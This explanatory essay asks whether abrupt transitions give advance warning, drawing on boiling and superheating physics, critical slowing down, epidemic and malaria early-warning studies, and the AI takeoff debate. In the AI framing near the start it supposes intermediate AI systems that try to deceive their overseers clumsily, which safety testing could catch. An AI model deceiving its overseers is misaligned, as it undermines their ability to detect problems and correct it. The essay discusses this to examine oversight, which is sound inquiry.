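# Do sudden changes give warning? Thresholds and early signs in boiling water, epidemics, technology and AI

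## The argument that sudden change gives warning

Many systems change little over a wide range of conditions and then a great deal over a narrow one. At sea level, water heated from 20 °C stays liquid until about 100 °C, when it turns to steam. An infectious disease dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, but it can spread widely if the average is above one. Researchers in ecology, climate science, medicine and finance have looked for early signs of such changes. People now ask whether a jump in the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems could also be detected beforehand.

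A *driver* is a quantity, such as temperature, whose slow change alters the state of a system. A *threshold* is a value of the driver at which the system's behaviour changes in kind, such as 100 °C for water at sea level or one new infection per case for a disease. In physics, a *phase transition* is a change between states of matter, such as freezing or boiling. Other fields use the term for any abrupt change of behaviour as a driver passes a threshold. A *precursor* is anything observable before a sudden change that makes the change more probable or helps to predict when it will happen.

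### The case for warning and the case against

The argument, by analogy with boiling water and COVID-19, is that a jump in AI capability should have a run-up that an attentive observer could follow. Boiling looks sudden, but a thermometer shows the water approaching it. COVID-19 overturned daily life in much of Europe and North America within a few weeks in March 2020, although reports of the disease had been public since January. *The Day It Becomes Obvious* (2026), an unsigned essay, likens the present state of AI to the early days of COVID. Another essay, *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, starts from a virus that dies out at 0.9 new infections per case but sweeps through a population at 1.1. It places the corresponding threshold for AI at the point where the technology becomes more adaptable than people are, and says "you can see it coming".

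An analogy with two cases would be weak evidence on its own, and the better defenders of the argument add a reason. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a commentary on a 2021 exchange between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, gives Christiano's version. He argues that whoever can build a remarkable device this year could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that it would still have been remarkable. People should therefore usually have noticed weaker versions of a transformative technology before it appears. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the wider dispute, applies this to safety testing. If abilities grow continuously, there must be intermediate systems, such as AI systems that try to deceive their overseers but do it badly. Developers who test for deception throughout would find these before any that deceive well, and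 could slow down or stop.

The strongest form of the argument allows the change itself to be sudden. Steam can differ sharply from water, provided that something measurable changes before the water boils.

Physics offers some support for the opposing claim, that a system can cross a threshold while everything an observer would think to measure stays the same. Hagstrom and Levin (2021) point out in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* that first-order phase transitions, which are abrupt and include boiling, have no precursors in the standard equilibrium theory. One can picture the system as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, where the theory places the ball in whichever valley is deeper. As the driver changes, the second valley sinks until it is the deeper one, and the equilibrium state switches. But the first valley has not changed shape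 at that moment, so the ball's response to small pushes gives no warning of the switch.

Chance alone can also push a system out of a stable state while its driver stays constant, and *Early warning signals* (2013), an assessment of the field from ecology, accepts that such shifts may be impossible to predict. In *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems*, George, Kachhara and Ambika (2021) describe networks of interacting units that suddenly synchronize as the links between them strengthen, with little or no warning near the threshold. For AI, the corresponding view is that trends measured on weaker systems stop applying beyond some level of generality, so that "there are no fire alarms", in the words of *Continuity Assumptions*, which disputes the view.

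The claim worth testing is that sudden changes usually give warning. A single clear case of a threshold crossed without any sign would refute the stronger claim that they always do. Whether they usually do depends on who could see the signs, how early, and how often the same signs appear when no sudden change follows.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

People disagree partly because "sudden" can mean three things. A change may be discontinuous, meaning that the quantity jumps from one value to another without passing through those in between. At its boiling point, for example, water can have the density of a liquid or of steam, but no stable density between the two. A change may also be continuous but fast, as when infections double every three days and 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month. Or the change may be slow and only its discovery sudden, as when someone's hearing fades over ten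 years and they find out from a single test.

Only the first of these rules out intermediate states. In the other two, intermediate states must exist, but people may not be looking for them or have time to use them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a commentary on a model of AI progress, compares the fast case to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but one still would not want to ski down it.

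Whether a change looks continuous can also depend on what one plots it against. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* gives the example of plotting an AI system's power against the computing hardware supplied to it. If the system began to improve itself, the curve would go straight up at a fixed amount of hardware. The change would still be continuous in time, which the graph doesn't show.

Boiling and COVID-19 are therefore an awkward pair of examples. Boiling is a discontinuous change at a threshold that everybody knows. The epidemic was continuous and fast, and many people noticed it late. Saying that they noticed it late almost implies that there were earlier signs to notice. The epidemic lends little support to the idea that a discontinuous change would give warning.

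People who notice a change late may also overestimate how easily they could have foreseen it. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Gloor (2024) recalls missing crucial features of developments in both COVID forecasting and AI, and feeling afterwards that a little more effort would have revealed them. Gloor adds that this may be hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it.

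### Four kinds of precursor

A *driver reading* measures how far the driver is from a known threshold. A phone's battery indicator is an example. The phone works as well at 5% as at 90%, so its behaviour gives no warning that it is about to switch off. The user is warned only by the percentage on the screen and by knowing that the phone switches off at zero. Jan Korbel, a researcher quoted in Complexity Science Hub's *When Systems Suddenly Tip* (2025), similarly says that freezing is easy to predict because we know the temperature at which it happens. If we didn't know that temperature, a thermometer would show only that the water was getting colder.

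A *fluctuation signal* is a change in how a system wobbles and recovers as it nears its threshold. For example, a spinning top that is losing speed rocks more and more widely before it falls. The theory uses the ball in the valley again, but now the valley flattens as the driver moves. Near the bottom, a small displacement shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is larger in a more steeply curved valley, so the typical recovery time is 1/λ. As the valley flattens, λ falls towards zero and the recovery time grows without limit, which is called *critical slowing down*. A long enough record can show two consequences. Each measurement becomes more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation), and the measurements scatter more widely because disturbances pile up before the system has absorbed them (rising variance).

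Fluctuation signals are attractive because they seem to require no knowledge of where the threshold lies. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) suggested that the same statistics might warn of trouble in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. According to a commentary published by the American Physical Society (APS), the signals are successful in a qualitative sense but can rarely predict exactly when the change will come. They also depend on the valley flattening, which has not yet happened when the balance tips in the first-order transition that Hagstrom and Levin describe.

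An *early instance* is a small or local occurrence of the new state before it becomes general, like the first drops of rain before a downpour. Somebody in the right place can recognise it without any theory. But a few drops often fall without a downpour following, so an early instance can be a false alarm.

*Hidden progress* occurs when the parts of a change come together gradually but a coarse measure does not register them. If a bridge takes three years to build, the number of cars crossing it each day stays at zero for those three years and then jumps to several thousand. The car count gives no warning of the jump, but anyone walking along the riverbank can see the bridge being built. The Complexity Science Hub describes a class of transitions in which a cascade of microscopic changes, hard to detect from outside, leaves a system vulnerable to a small shock. Stefan Thurner, one of the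 researchers, compares this to wars that seem to break out suddenly after a long run of political tensions and diplomatic incidents. The comparison is loose, because the study rests on simulations of small magnetic units and uses no historical data.

The idea of hidden progress applies to AI. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical values. Training alters those values step by step so that the network makes smaller errors on a set of examples, and the training loss measures that error during training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing finished systems. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks for one benchmark, BIG-bench. On most of those tasks, scores rose steadily as models got larger, but on some, scores stayed near zero and then jumped.

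### How to judge a warning

The interval between a warning and the event is the *lead time*, and it has to be longer than the time needed to act. A smoke alarm that sounds two minutes before a staircase becomes impassable will save a person who needs one minute to get out, but not one who needs five. In the comments on *Continuity Assumptions*, one reader imagines a new kind of AI that trains from the level of a preschool child to far beyond any human in 24 hours, and asks what good it does that the path was continuous. The essay's author replies that developers control the training and can halt it if their oversight reacts quickly enough. Another commenter concludes that the debate should be about whether the change happens faster than people can respond, rather than whether it is continuous. That seems right about the value of a warning, but the author's point still holds, because developers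 can stop a change partway only if it is continuous.

A *false alarm* is a warning with no event after it, and a *miss* is an event that came without warning. For any given sign, an observer who reacts to fainter traces will miss fewer events but raise more false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) plots this trade-off for statistics such as rising variance, and finds that reliable detection can be difficult even when the system behaves as the theory assumes. Some false alarms are not really errors. George and colleagues give the example of epilepsy, where a signal may correctly show that the brain has become susceptible to a seizure that the brain's own regulation then prevents.

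How much a warning is worth depends heavily on how common the event is. Suppose that a sign appears before 90% of events and also in 10% of the cases where no event follows, and that events follow in 2% of all cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 end in an event, and the sign appears in 18 of them. Of the other 980, it appears in 98. So the sign turns up 116 times, and an event follows 18 times:

P(event | sign) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

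A sign that precedes nine out of ten events is thus a false alarm about 84% of the time it appears. It is still useful because its presence raises the probability of an event from 2% to 16%, and its absence lowers it to about 0.2%. Whether 16% justifies action depends on the drawbacks of acting. If events occurred in 20% of cases instead of 2%, the same sign would be correct about 69% of the time it appeared.

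In beehives, a warning sign exists but predicts collapse poorly. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three questions: whether theory predicts a signal, whether the available measurements are good enough to detect it, and whether detecting it helps to predict the event. In their models of honeybee colonies, collapse comes when the death rate of foraging bees passes a threshold, and critical slowing down precedes it. The expected trends reached statistical significance in simulated records 10,000 days long (over 27 years), but practical monitoring seldom yields records long or dense enough. The trends also appeared in temperature records from real hives, but they did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly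 better predictor, though still a modest one.

People who argue from history tend to leave out the cases that survived. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held conditions constant, so nothing was pushing the population towards a threshold, and selected the 266 runs in which it collapsed by chance. In many of these, variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse, as if a real threshold had been approaching. A population that drifts to extinction by chance has to take a series of steps in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery.

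The prosecutor's fallacy confuses the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence with the probability that a person who matches it is innocent. Similarly, the probability of seeing a sign given that a collapse followed differs from the probability of a collapse given the sign. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with many repetitions avoid this error because they include the runs in which nothing happened. Anyone can boil water repeatedly, but a study of COVID-19 alone leaves out the outbreaks that looked similar in their first weeks and then faded.

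## Water coming to the boil

If no heat escapes, a litre of tap water at 20 °C in a metal pan on a 2-kilowatt hob warms by about half a degree a second and reaches 100 °C in a little under three minutes. A cook can see, hear and measure several signs that the water is approaching the boil, and some are more useful than others.

Small bubbles appear on the sides and base long before the water boils. They look like the first steam but are mostly air. The American public broadcasters WFIU and WTIU explain that hot water cannot hold as much dissolved oxygen as cold water. Based on figures from the University of Cambridge, water at its boiling temperature holds only about a sixtieth of the air it could hold near freezing. The bubbles are therefore a rough reading of the driver, temperature, and show only that the water has warmed. They also give false alarms, since a glass of cold water left out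 overnight gathers the same bubbles without ever boiling.

Steam bubbles then form at the base, where the water is hottest. Each one breaks free, rises a fraction of an inch into cooler water, condenses and collapses with a click. Thousands of these clicks a second make the roar of a kettle. This is an early instance of boiling, since the steam is real but confined to a thin layer. The Naked Scientists' *Why does the kettle get louder as the water heats up* also explains the quieter spell just before boiling, when the water is hot throughout and the bubbles no longer implode as they rise. Jean-André De Luc, an 18th-century Genevan scientist, found that the stages from hissing to a full boil covered about 95 to 100 °C, according to the University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling*. The hob described above heats the water through those five degrees in about ten seconds.

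A thermometer gives a longer warning. At 70 °C the water has 30 degrees to go, or about a minute of heating. Temperature drives the boiling, and it is the only one of the signs that, combined with the rate of heating, shows when the water will boil.

Once the water boils, its temperature stops rising because the energy goes into latent heat, which turns liquid into vapour without warming it. The litre took about 335 kilojoules to heat from 20 to 100 °C, but it needs about 2,260 more to turn entirely into steam, which takes the hob around 19 minutes. This plateau starts when boiling does, so it cannot warn of boiling. It also hides the approach of another sudden change, when the pan runs dry and overheats. The thermometer stays near 100 °C while the water boils away, but the falling water level shows that the pan is getting closer to running dry.

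### Why a bubble needs a starting point

Water at 100 °C does not have to boil. Surface tension, the pull that makes a liquid's surface behave like a stretched skin, squeezes any bubble inside the liquid. A bubble of radius r survives only if the pressure inside it exceeds the pressure outside by more than

Δp = 2γ/r

where γ is the surface tension, about 0.059 newtons per metre for water at 100 °C. At exactly 100 °C and sea level, the pressure of the steam only equals that of the atmosphere, so nothing is left over to hold the bubble open. The water has to be hotter than its boiling point, and the extra temperature is its *superheat*.

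For a bubble with a radius of 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre), the formula gives an excess pressure of 11,800 pascals, or about 12% of atmospheric pressure. Steam pressure rises by roughly 3,600 pascals per degree near 100 °C, so the bubble needs about 3 °C of superheat. A 1-micrometre bubble needs ten times the excess pressure, which is more than one atmosphere. That takes about 23 °C of superheat, rather than the 33 °C it would take at a constant rate, because steam pressure rises faster as the water gets hotter.

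The smallest bubbles are therefore the hardest to sustain, which is awkward because a bubble that forms from nothing has to start small. The energy needed to make one is

W = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δp

The first term is the energy needed to create the bubble's surface, and the second is the energy gained as the vapour expands. W rises to a peak at r = 2γ/Δp and then falls. A bubble smaller than this radius shrinks, while a larger one grows, needing less pressure as it does. *Nucleation* is the formation of the first bubble large enough to grow. At 23 °C of superheat, the peak is tens of millions of times the typical thermal energy of a molecule, so the random motion of molecules practically never produces such a bubble.

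In a kitchen pan, steam bubbles usually start from air trapped in scratches a few micrometres wide. Water evaporates into the air pocket, so the bubble starts with a radius of several micrometres, which is large enough to avoid most of the barrier to its formation. The water around it then needs to be only a few degrees above its boiling point, and the base of the pan easily provides that heat. De Luc estimated that the layer of water touching the heated surface had to reach about 112 °C for what he considered true boiling. The widest scratches produce steam first, and narrower ones follow as the base gets hotter. A cook sees boiling build up gradually largely because the pan is uneven and the water is impure.

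### Overheating without bubbles

Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, repeated old experiments that removed these flaws. Even with ordinary vessels, the boiling temperature varied by 3 °C. It was lowest in metal, higher in glass and highest in some ceramics. When he boiled water beforehand to drive out the air and then heated it gently, often nothing visible happened for a long while, and then the water exploded. Chang recorded 108 to 109 °C just before the explosion.

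De Luc reached 112.2 °C in 1772, after four weeks of shaking a flask to get the air out. Later experimenters reached much higher temperatures, as the University of Cambridge's *The superheating race* describes. François Donny reached 137 °C with airless water in 1846. Louis Dufour reported 178 °C in 1861 by floating drops of water in other liquids, so that they touched no solid surface. Georg Krebs reached an estimated 200 °C in 1869.

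This was water at the same pressure as in a kitchen, but without the hiss and the streams of small bubbles. A thermometer would still show that the water had passed its normal boiling point, but not when it would erupt, which might be at 108 °C or at 137 °C depending on the vessel and the remaining air. According to the University of Cambridge's *Experiment 6*, putting a thermometer into strongly superheated water even starts violent boiling, because bubbles form on its rough tip.

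Superheated water sometimes gives a warning. When Chang slowly heated water that still contained air, it started to boil normally at around 100 °C and then began to "bump", releasing large bubbles at irregular intervals. Anyone who recognised bumping would have known that it was dangerous to stand close.

### First-order and second-order transitions

Boiling is a *first-order* transition between two separate stable states, and the liquid need not become less stable before it boils. In a *second-order* transition, the old state loses stability and the new one grows out of it without a jump. For example, when iron cools below about 770 °C, it becomes magnetic, with its magnetisation growing continuously from zero.

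Water also has a second-order transition, at its critical point. When water is heated in a strong, sealed container, the pressure rises and liquid and steam remain side by side. The steam becomes denser and the liquid less dense until, at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, the two are identical. Close to that point, patches of slightly higher and lower density form and dissolve throughout the fluid, and they grow larger as the point gets nearer. When they are about as wide as a wavelength of light, roughly half a micrometre, they scatter light and the clear fluid turns milky. This *critical opalescence* is a fluctuation signal visible to the naked eye. But it precedes the merging of liquid and gas into one phase, a much gentler event than an exploding flask.

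Hagstrom and Levin use one formula to show why the two kinds of transition differ. It gives the free energy of a magnet, a quantity that is lowest in the magnet's equilibrium state:

F = Nμ(−hm + aTm² + bm⁴)

Here m is the magnetisation, h is an external magnetic field, T is the temperature measured from the critical point, and the other letters are positive constants. With no field and T above zero, F has a single valley at m = 0. The curvature at the bottom is proportional to T, so the recovery time grows as 1/T as the magnet cools towards T = 0. This is critical slowing down. The distance over which neighbouring regions fluctuate together grows as 1/√T. Both increase before any magnetisation appears.

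When T stays below zero and the field h changes instead, F has two valleys, one for each direction of magnetisation. As h passes through zero, the other valley becomes the deeper one and the equilibrium magnetisation jumps, but recovery times and correlation distances stay finite.

A real magnet may not jump at that moment, because a ridge still separates the valleys. It can stay in the shallower valley, and physicists then call it metastable. Hagstrom and Levin's example is diamond, which would be more stable as graphite but practically never changes. Superheated water is also metastable, and its ridge is the energy needed to form a bubble. If the field keeps increasing, the old valley disappears at a *spinodal point* h₀. Near that point, the system's response to small changes in the field grows as |h − h₀|^(−1/2), and its recovery time grows without limit. Fluctuation signals can therefore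 precede a sudden jump, provided that the system stays in the old valley until that valley has almost disappeared. According to Hagstrom and Levin, physicists generally believe that thermal fluctuations push real systems over the ridge too early for these signals to appear. In a pan, scratches let bubbles form within a few degrees of the boiling point.

Hagstrom and Levin expect the indicators to work better where random thermal motion hardly matters and the parts of a system differ in strength. They simulate a bundle of fibres that share a load equally, each with its own breaking point. When one fibre snaps, the others carry more, and some of them may snap too. The average size of these avalanches grows as (σc − σ)^(−1/2) as the load σ approaches the failure load σc. In the simulation, the bundle failed at time 0.25. With data up to 0.10, a parabola fitted the avalanches better than a curve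 that rises to infinity. With data up to 0.15 or later, the curve that rises to infinity fitted far better, and the predicted time of failure became more accurate as the data extended closer to it. The warning came well before failure, but in a single simulated bundle whose mathematics the forecasters knew. Hagstrom and Levin add that similar patterns appear near an ordinary critical point, where no collapse follows.

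Some evidence suggests that first-order transitions can give more warning than the equilibrium theory allows. In *Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022), Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated grids of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. It distinguished runs heading for a first-order transition from other runs with 96% accuracy, compared with more than 99% for second-order transitions. This result fits Hagstrom and Levin's account better than it may seem to, because the researchers took the transition time for first-order runs from the simulated data, so the network could learn from the metastable period after the deeper valley had switched. The comparison runs also stayed far from the threshold, which made them easier to tell apart.

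Dylewsky and colleagues then tried the method on abrupt shifts in four climate models. They scored it by the probability that it ranked a case with a shift above a case without one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 90% to below 50%. They think it plausible that many of the shifts, such as rare extreme events, had no precursor.

### The boiling crisis

Engineers cool nuclear reactors and powerful computer chips by letting water or another fluid boil on a hot surface. The driver is the heat flux, the power passing through each unit of surface area. Above a critical heat flux, the separate bubbles give way to a continuous blanket of vapour. Vapour carries heat away poorly, so the surface temperature rises sharply and may destroy the heater. This is called the *boiling crisis*. According to *On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019), the critical heat flux is a regulatory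 limit for commercial pressurised water reactors worldwide.

This threshold has no agreed formula, unlike the boiling point. It changes with the fluid and with the heater's shape and surface texture, and researchers still dispute what triggers the crisis. A power meter is little help to an operator who does not know the limit for that surface.

Bubbles merge more as the boiling crisis approaches. Zhang, Seong and Bucci (2018), in *Percolative scale-free behavior in the boiling crisis*, filmed a small transparent heater from below with a high-speed infrared camera while raising the power in steps. At 300 kilowatts per square metre, most bubbles were isolated. At 800 they often merged, and large patches of vapour appeared. The crisis came at 1,170. By then the patches had no typical size, and the number with area A fell off roughly as 1/A^1.5, a pattern characteristic of second-order transitions.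 Zhang and colleagues had to cut the power at once to save the heater, so they used a computer model to study what would happen next. In the model, the largest patch rapidly absorbed all the others.

The merged patches are the beginnings of the vapour blanket, and the change in their sizes resembles a fluctuation signal. An abrupt and destructive transition can therefore be preceded by visible signs, even though ordinary boiling in a clean flask may not be.

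The same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then tested whether a neural network could estimate how close a boiling surface was to the crisis. In *Decrypting the boiling crisis through data-driven exploration of high-resolution infrared thermometry measurements*, Ravichandran, Su and colleagues (2021) boiled water on four surfaces, one plain and three with different microscopic coatings. They used the network to predict the critical heat flux divided by the actual heat flux, a ratio that is 2 at half the limit and 1 at the crisis. The network's 17 inputs were the number of bubble-forming sites per unit area and 16 statistics of the infrared radiation at those sites, such as its average, its spread, and how quickly it changed in space and time. They gave it no information about the heat flux or the surface.

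They trained the network on 85% of the data from three surfaces, then tested it on the remainder and on the fourth surface, which was not in the training data. Its estimates were off by about 4% on average, so a typical estimate would have missed a true ratio of 1.5 by about 0.06. MIT's *Infrared cameras and artificial intelligence provide insight into boiling* describes this as 96% accuracy, which a reader could mistake for predicting 96 crises out of 100. MIT also states that all 17 inputs contributed significantly, but Ravichandran and colleagues found that they could drop eight of them, the finer details of the radiation's distribution, without losing accuracy. Three properties of the bubbles were needed together: the density of sites, the size of the bubbles, and the fraction of time that a site has a bubble growing on it.

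In effect, the network gives a driver reading without anyone needing to know the threshold beforehand. It can do this because it was trained on data from heaters that the researchers had already taken to the boiling crisis. It estimates how close a heater is to its limit, not when it will get there, since a heater held at 95% of its limit may run indefinitely. The tests used still water at atmospheric pressure, whereas the water in a pressurised reactor flows at more than 100 atmospheres.

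Ravichandran and colleagues planned to develop a real-time monitor, according to AIP's *Machine learning enables new approach to solve the boiling crisis* (2021). Other groups have trained detectors on sound and on ordinary images, as *Domain-knowledge Inspired Pseudo Supervision (DIPS) for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Models* (2023) describes. Such detectors are still difficult to apply to new equipment. *A novel visual data-based diagnostic approach for estimation of regime transition* (2025) cites image-based estimates of heat flux with errors below 10%, but adds that the models behind them generalise poorly and that researchers still do not agree on the dominant mechanisms of boiling.

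The kettle is weak evidence that sudden changes give warning. Its hiss comes from uneven heating, and its bubbles form easily because of dissolved air and scratches. The thermometer is useful because people have boiled water many times before and recorded the temperature. When De Luc and Chang removed the air and the uneven heating, the water boiled explosively.

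## An infection approaching the point where it can spread

Suppose travellers keep bringing an infection into a town where each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Each introduction starts a short chain of cases that dies out. Over the years this average, called the reproduction number or R, slowly rises because immunity wanes or the pathogen adapts to people. The townspeople cannot observe R directly, but they can count cases.

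An imported case infects R people on average, those people infect R² more between them, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the total is finite:

average outbreak size = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average outbreak has 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, counting the imported case. Most of the growth comes near the threshold. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a case on average, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten.

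These small outbreaks are early instances of an epidemic, and their average size can also be used to estimate the driver, R. If outbreaks average four cases, R must be about 0.75. In practice, the average is hard to estimate because outbreak sizes vary so much. If each case infects others independently and at random, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of introduced cases infect nobody else, and outbreak size has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. Someone who averaged ten outbreaks could easily get 4 or 20. Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, add that such methods need well-defined chains of transmission, which health authorities often cannot reconstruct.

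### Why recovery slows down

Fluctuation signals require only the total number of cases over time. Let γ be the recovery rate, so that the average infectious period is 1/γ. An infected person recovers at rate γ and, by infecting R people over a period of 1/γ, causes new infections at rate γR. The number of cases therefore changes by γR − γ per case, which is negative when R is below 1. If a busload of infected visitors leaves the town with more cases than usual, the excess shrinks on average as e^(−λt), where

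λ = γ(1 − R)

With a five-day infectious period, γ is 0.2 per day and the return time 1/λ is 5/(1 − R) days. That is 10 days at R = 0.5, 50 days at 0.9 and 500 days at 0.99. The return time lengthens as R approaches 1 because each case comes closer to replacing itself before it recovers. This lengthening is called critical slowing down.

The two usual statistics follow from λ. In a short time dt, random disturbances of strength σ add σ²dt to the variance. Recovery shrinks every deviation by a fraction λdt, which removes 2λdt times the variance, since variance is the average of squared deviations. The two effects balance when

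variance = σ²/(2λ)

After an interval τ, a fraction e^(−λτ) of a deviation is left, and newer, unrelated disturbances account for the rest of the value. Hence

autocorrelation = exp(−λτ)

For counts taken a week apart, the autocorrelation is 0.50 at R = 0.5, 0.87 at R = 0.9 and 0.99 at R = 0.99. The variance grows fivefold between R = 0.5 and R = 0.9 if σ stays constant. It should grow faster in a real infection, because infections and recoveries are themselves random events and more cases bring more of them. The autocorrelation does not depend on σ, so if the variance rises and the autocorrelation does not, stronger disturbances are a likelier explanation than a rising R.

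As R rises above 1, the steady level of infection grows from zero without a jump. This makes it more like a second-order transition, for which theory predicts a warning, than like boiling.

### Measuring it in a moving window

To look for slowing down in a record of monthly cases, an analyst takes a window of, say, 40 months and subtracts any slow trend. The variance is the average squared deviation from that trend within the window. For the autocorrelation, the analyst multiplies each month's deviation by the previous month's, averages the products and divides by the variance. The analyst then moves the window forward one month and repeats the calculation. Kendall's correlation coefficient measures how consistently each statistic rises over time. It is the share of all pairs of dates in which the statistic rose minus the share in which it fell, so a value of +1 means that it never fell.

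Short windows give rough estimates. By the formulas that George and colleagues list, an autocorrelation of 0.5 estimated from 40 values has a standard error of at least 0.14, and the variance has a standard error of at least 23%. A longer window reduces the error but mixes old conditions with new ones. Slowing down makes the estimates even rougher near the threshold, where the signal is largest, because the window then covers fewer return times. At R = 0.99, 40 months contain only about two and a half return times.

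Neighbouring windows share 39 of their 40 months, so the statistics change gradually from one window to the next and often show a trend by chance. An analyst therefore has to compare the trend with trends in records where no threshold was approaching.

### Malaria on the Kericho tea estates

Harris, Hay and Drake (2020), in *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, applied the method to monthly case counts from a company hospital that served two fairly isolated tea plantations. The drug chloroquine had kept malaria mostly under control there and was still fully effective in December 1981. Resistant parasites then spread, and in April 1993 the hospital recorded about two and a half times as many cases as in any earlier month.

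Harris and colleagues calculated ten statistics in 40-month windows between those dates. They then shuffled the months 10,000 times and counted how often a shuffled record had a stronger trend than the real one, which gave a p-value for each statistic. To imitate live monitoring, they started with the data up to April 1985 and repeated the test as they added each month.

Nine of the ten statistics rose, but only five had a p-value below 0.05 at any point in the last 96 months. The first was the month-to-month change in variance, about 65 months before the outbreak, but this signal faded within a few months. The evidence from autocorrelation strengthened sharply 24 months before the outbreak. The p-value for autocovariance, the unscaled version of autocorrelation, fell below 0.05 at 15 months before, and the p-value for variance did so at four months. The average number of cases rose at almost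 every step, yet its p-value was 0.157, because a moving window easily produces a trend.

The evidence for a warning at Kericho is suggestive but weaker than the list of lead times implies. Ten independent statistics, each with a 5% chance of a false signal, would produce at least one 40% of the time. The ten here are related, which lowers that figure, but testing them every month raises it. The test is also probably too lenient, because shuffling removes any steady autocorrelation that the record had all along, and records with steady autocorrelation drift more by chance than shuffled ones. Harris and colleagues also took the month of the outbreak as the time when R passed 1, although theory predicts a delay between the two, so some of the later signals may have come after the threshold.

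Hospital deaths gave a more direct sign. According to *Meteorologic Influences on Plasmodium falciparum Malaria in the Highland Tea Estates*, the share of malaria patients who died in hospital rose from 1.3% in the 1960s to 6% in the 1990s, most likely because chloroquine was failing. Drug resistance pushed R upwards, so this share was a crude measure of what was driving the change. Alarms based on case counts alone had a mixed record in the same region. In *Defining and Detecting Malaria Epidemics in the Highlands of Western Kenya*, Hay, Simba and colleagues (2002) tested three simple rules on children's admissions at three health facilities. All three rules detected the two epidemic years at one site. At the other two sites, one rule detected both epidemic years but also raised many false alarms.

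### Mumps, whooping cough and measles

Kericho is one place where malaria did return, and a fairer test includes places where the disease stayed away. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) found good support for the theory in simulations. Brett and Rohani later simulated 10,000 histories of an infection, half with R rising to 1 and half with no trend in R. A learning algorithm used these histories to work out how to weight eight statistics into a single risk score between 0 and 1, and which score should trigger an alarm. They then applied the score to records of real diseases without adjusting it further.

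England began vaccinating infants against mumps in 1988, and cases fell quickly. Outbreaks returned across the country in 2004 and 2005, mainly among people of university age. The national score had crossed the alarm level about four years earlier, around 2000. Before 2000, an average of 4.6 of the 157 local authorities were above the alarm level in any week. At the start of 2004, 23 were above it. Most authorities with an alarm before 2004 later had large outbreaks. But Brett and Rohani counted a relatively large number of false alarms over the years and worry that users would stop paying attention. A higher alarm level removes many of the false alarms but shortens the lead time. The score also did not predict how large an outbreak would be.

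For whooping cough in the United States, Brett and Rohani compared 37 states where the disease resurged between 1980 and 2000 (counting Washington, DC, as a state) with 12 where it did not. From 1990, almost all of the 37 were above the alarm level, but so were 30 to 50% of the 12. If all 37 and five of the 12 raised an alarm, 37 of the 42 alarms, or 88%, were correct. That figure is high largely because three-quarters of the states had a resurgence. If only one state in ten had been heading for a resurgence, alarms with the same error rates would have been correct about 21% of the time. Brett and Rohani classified states as resurgent if their cases trended upward over the same 20 years, so the score partly reflected an increase that had already begun.

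The lead times for other diseases were shorter. In Madagascar's 2017 plague season, the alarm came 27 days after the first reported case and about 30 days before the main outbreak. In Puerto Rico, it came 18 months before a 2006 outbreak of one type of dengue and about six months before a 2008 outbreak of another. The score also raised an alarm for the first of these types in 1998, but no large outbreak followed. It could not predict the return of a third type in 2007, because that type had died out on the island and there were no cases to analyse.

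Nobody can tell from real records exactly when R passed 1, so an apparent warning signal may have another cause. In *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by simulating measles with a model fitted to 11 years of weekly cases from four cities in Niger. A large measles outbreak leaves most people immune, and R then climbs back towards 1 as susceptible children are born. They simulated this recovery 500 times for each city and each starting level of susceptibility, and compared the first half of the approach to R = 1 with the second half.

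Variance and autocorrelation separated the two halves well, often almost perfectly, when the starting pool of susceptible people was very small and R therefore rose slowly. The signals were already weak in most of the cities when the pool started at half its usual size, and outbreaks often leave more people susceptible than that. In further simulations, the pool fell below half its usual size in all outbreaks in Niamey, but in only 26% in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez.

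The studies also differ on which statistics to watch. Brett and Rohani's score relies most on skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation, which describe the shape and relative spread of the case counts. Tredennick and colleagues found that all three did poorly on their own. The results are compatible because Brett and Rohani's algorithm uses the imbalance between the three. But a health official facing a new disease would not know in advance which statistic to trust.

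In *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies of this kind, including several on COVID-19 waves. Signs of slowing down appeared in 36 of them, but the share of outbreaks that the methods detected ranged from 3% to 100%, and the lead time ranged from 10 days to 68 months. More than half of the studies used simulated data.

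### An experiment on a whole lake

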